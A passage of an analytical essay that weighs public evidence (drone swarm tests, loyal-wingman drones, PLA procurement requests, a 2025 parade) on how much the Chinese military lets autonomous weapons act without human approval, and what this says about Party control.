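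CETC made more modest claims in its own article in September. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company said its industry had mastered route planning, the division of tasks and recovery from jamming, and that swarms could screen targets and see through camouflage. CETC said swarms still had trouble with small targets in cluttered surroundings, with inventing tactics against an enemy who adapts, and with combining different types of drone. It also complained that the industry paid too much attention to hype. These admissions make its claims about what works more credible, though CETC was still advertising. The research priorities Liang reports include more autonomous coordination and better resistance to jamming, but not a more reliable way for a headquarters to recall a swarm.

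On 20 January 2026, CCTV showed a test by the PLA's own National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, algorithms divided up the tasks and switched drones between scouting, diversion and attack. DroneXL (2026) adds that the drones settle these roles by communicating with one another, and that they plan their own routes when an enemy jams them. Instead of flying each aircraft, the soldier might order the swarm to disable a radar, and the drones would decide which of them should draw fire and which should attack it.

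No soldier could approve every step taken by 200 drones, so in this test a PLA institution let machines act without step-by-step approval. But a drone can be given the attacking role without being permitted to attack, and the accounts of the test do not mention who could give that permission. The test was also a university experiment, and Atlas was a manufacturer's demonstration. Neither establishes that a combat unit has rehearsed a live attack that no person approved.

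### The drone beside the pilot

The air force is developing drones that fly with piloted jets, often called "loyal wingmen". The best-documented is the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone. According to the South China Morning Post, the air force released a film in November 2025 in which the GJ-11 flew in front of a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare jet. On the soundtrack, a controller tells the J-20's pilot that the drone is in position, and the pilot confirms that they are working together.

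The Defense Post judged that the drone was flying in formation autonomously or semi-autonomously and was not performing complicated manoeuvres with the jets. Holding formation is navigation, the easiest kind of decision to delegate. Accounts of the film do not describe the drone choosing or attacking a target. The film also came from a publicity department, which could have recorded the voices separately.

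Satellite images from a month before the film had shown GJ-11s in "at least a semi-operational state", according to The War Zone's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*. Combat units have been working out how to use such drones since at least 2024, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*. Its evidence is a claim by a maintenance worker linked to a J-20 brigade in Anhui province, who said the unit had helped to validate "coordinated penetration operations", probably a way of getting past enemy air defences. That claim does not show whether the pilot or the drone would choose which radar to attack.

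The intended arrangement is clearer for another drone, the FH-97A, which researchers at NIDS describe as an aircraft that a pilot controls remotely from a crewed jet. It could scout, act as a decoy, mark targets, jam radars or release its own small munitions. But Chinese state media have said more advanced drones will be able to strike targets without human guidance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*.

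If the PLA does keep the pilot in charge, it would satisfy China's public promises of human control and might catch some of the software's mistakes. But a pilot approaching enemy radars at high speed has no commissar to consult and little attention to spare, so the pilot would give the Party much less supervision than a ship's captain with a commissar on the bridge. A rule that a pilot must approve each attack would therefore be better evidence of caution about software than of Party control.

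### Software that drafts and assigns

Command software is harder to track than drones because it can't be displayed in a parade. Most of the evidence comes from the requests for proposals. In one, the PLA sought help with planning by operational-level commanders in response to major events. In others, it sought a "collaborative tactical cloud", a fast network linking reconnaissance with supporting fire, and a way to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A fourth request mentioned scheduling by a "human or agent", which suggests that the PLA was willing, at least in simulations, to let software assign tasks.

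In these systems the machine would combine reports, rank or match targets, and perhaps assign units to them. We can only infer what the commander would still approve. Desmarais (2026) reports in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* that an American think tank reviewed PLA Daily articles and found a model in which the commander sets the intent and AI carries it out. The software would act as "digital staff officers" who assign tasks and coordinate the fighting as it happens. That role goes well beyond drafting, because sending a battery to fire on a bridge, for example, uses the commander's authority. But these newspaper articles describe a future system, so they are weaker evidence than the contracts, which are themselves mostly for prototypes.

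At sea, the PLA has announced a narrower use of AI. The navy is fitting the frigate *Qinzhou* with an algorithm that reveals blind spots during air-defence engagements, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). As described, the algorithm aids the crew, and the article does not suggest that it fires missiles. A destroyer crew with 100 seconds to stop an incoming missile could use such help and still decide for itself whether to fire.

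Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told Military Times, as Wortzel also argues, that effective use of AI requires decentralized decisions. But Probasco and colleagues note that decision-support systems can also centralize command, and the software for controlling 80 aircraft might do so. Such purchases fit the substitution argument, though an air force might want the same software because it has more drones than trained operators.

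Bresnick told Military Times that the government fears the information AI might use or produce, because it could contradict the Party's ideals, and that officials "don't want to lose control over it". This concern is political but has little to do with weapons. If he is right, the Party may be stricter about a model that summarizes foreign news for generals than about one that steers a drone. But several of the requests were for tools that search foreign and domestic sources to forecast social unrest and political tension, so the PLA was at least willing to try software that might report something unwelcome.

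### On parade, in training and at the Politburo

On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded a large collection of unmanned systems through Beijing. They included two very large unmanned submarines, one of them a minelayer called the AJX-002, as well as drones resembling loyal wingmen, remote-controlled mine-clearing vehicles, and robot dogs, according to Asia Society's *China’s Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout*. Television announcers described drones as AI-enabled, but Bresnick asked in Desmarais's article whether this meant they pick targets or only navigate.

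The government had said in August that all the equipment came from "currently active main battle systems", according to Janes. That may overstate how ready some of it was. The War Zone's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* could say only that one new unmanned fighter might be ready to fly or might be "a very authentic mock-up". A parade is good evidence of what China's leaders want others to believe they have. It is also some evidence that they are not embarrassed by unmanned weapons, since they could have left them out.

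The minelayer involves an old form of delegation, since a mine explodes under whatever ship sets it off, without an officer's approval. Laying mines off a foreign port is a bigger decision because it could begin a blockade or a war. Beijing keeps that decision until the last moment if the submarine must receive a signal before it releases its mines, but has already decided when the submarine sails if the release follows a timetable. No public account of the parade explains which method the PLA plans to use.

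At the Politburo session of 30 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of unmanned technologies, with a reminder that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command", according to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026). Xinhua's official summary pairs this call with demands for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions and better supervision of major projects. The summary does not describe unmanned weapons as a danger to the Party's command or reserve any decision for people.

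The summary is only a page long, so that omission is weak evidence. But it does mention realistic tests, which reduce the risk that a weapon will fail, and supervision of projects, which reduces the risk that a corrupt official will accept a bad one. A leader would want both if he intended to use such weapons and worried about the people supplying them.

Training has moved in the same direction. Morris and colleagues consider it most noteworthy that the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements, where it used to hold one-off exercises. On 4 January, CCTV showed a navy unit using shipborne missiles to try to shoot down several waves of low-flying attack drones. The published description does not mention whether ships may fire automatically, though such a drill would be an excellent place to learn this because each wave leaves less time to ask permission.

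In August 2026 the army released footage of soldiers training alongside robot dogs and small drones (China Military Online, *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training*, 2026). American analysts disagree about such footage. Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) insist in *China's War Wolves* that China's armed robots "are not propaganda props". Bresnick told Desmarais that he does not trust the videos, because somebody off-screen may be controlling the robot. If so, the robot is remote-controlled and the army has not delegated any decisions to it.

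The PLA also uses armed drones for cautious purposes. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) describes another film from August, in which two reconnaissance drones and an armed one, the GJ-3A, gather intelligence for the army, navy and rocket force. When the reconnaissance drones return to base, the GJ-3A takes over and keeps watching the target.

### A capability and a permission

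Suppose the PLA buys Atlas and its software has three settings. In the first, the operator approves each target. In the second, the operator approves a type of target and an area, and the drones choose and attack targets within those limits. In the third, the drones may attack anything the software classifies as military. Test footage would look much the same under all three. Only the orders to the operator would differ, and the PLA does not publish those, so outsiders would struggle to tell which setting was in use. The American Altius drone poses the same difficulty.

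A test range is also the easiest place to permit autonomy, because nobody dies if the software picks the wrong one of three dummy targets. A commander who allows the third setting there might forbid it over the Taiwan Strait, where the software could mistake a coastguard cutter for a warship.

Peacetime restrictions may not last, however. A Party committee that had insisted on approving each target in peacetime might drop that requirement in the first hour of a war if the enemy began jamming the operator's link. If the software already had that setting, the change might take only a few seconds. War could also make the rules stricter for a while. Beijing might forbid unmanned attacks on American ships while it still hoped to keep the United States out of the war, even if it allowed them against Taiwanese ships.

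A capability therefore shows the most the PLA could delegate without further engineering, but reveals little about how much it actually delegates. Frank O'Donnell of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network told Desmarais that fully autonomous weapons are probably not China's goal, because its government has so often emphasized human control. His forecast rests on official statements, and the equipment would let China go further than those statements if its leaders changed their minds.

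### Which predictions survive

The rival explanations make different predictions about what the PLA buys and practises:

| Explanation | Prediction | What the record indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Party control, strong version | The PLA avoids weapons that can act out of contact | Mostly contradicted, since a PLA university tests swarms that keep working when jammed and a state-owned maker advertises the same ability |
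| Party control, moderate version | The PLA acquires such weapons but has a supervised person approve attacks | Cannot be tested without the rules for using them |
| Slow dual command | The PLA buys faster software, but commanders and commissars still take time to agree | Requests confirm the first half, and no published exercise measures the second |
| Substitution for distrusted officers | The PLA buys systems that monitor personnel or let fewer people control more weapons | Supported as a description of demand, but a shortage of skilled operators would produce similar requests |
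| Professional and technical caution | The PLA starts with sensing and navigation, and tries things out cheaply | Supported, though a careful buyer with any motive would do this |

This evidence counts most against the strong version of the Party-control argument, because that version made the prediction that was easiest to disprove. The PLA has not confirmed buying Atlas, and a university's experiment does not commit any fleet or brigade to using the technology. But an institution that found such weapons politically unacceptable would be unlikely to develop them at its own university and celebrate them on national television.

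The moderate version of the argument survives partly because it is hard to disprove. The PLA would confirm it by buying thousands of autonomous drones and locking the software that lets them attack on their own. But as far as outsiders can see, the PLA would buy and parade the same equipment if it planned to leave that software unlocked.

A PLA procurement request could still distinguish between the explanations. Requiring an operator to confirm each target would be consistent with nearly all of them, but requiring a lock that opens only when both the commander and the political commissar enter a code would point much more clearly to Party control. Probasco and colleagues plan to examine the PLA's requests for robots and autonomous vehicles next, and those are the public documents most likely to contain such a requirement.
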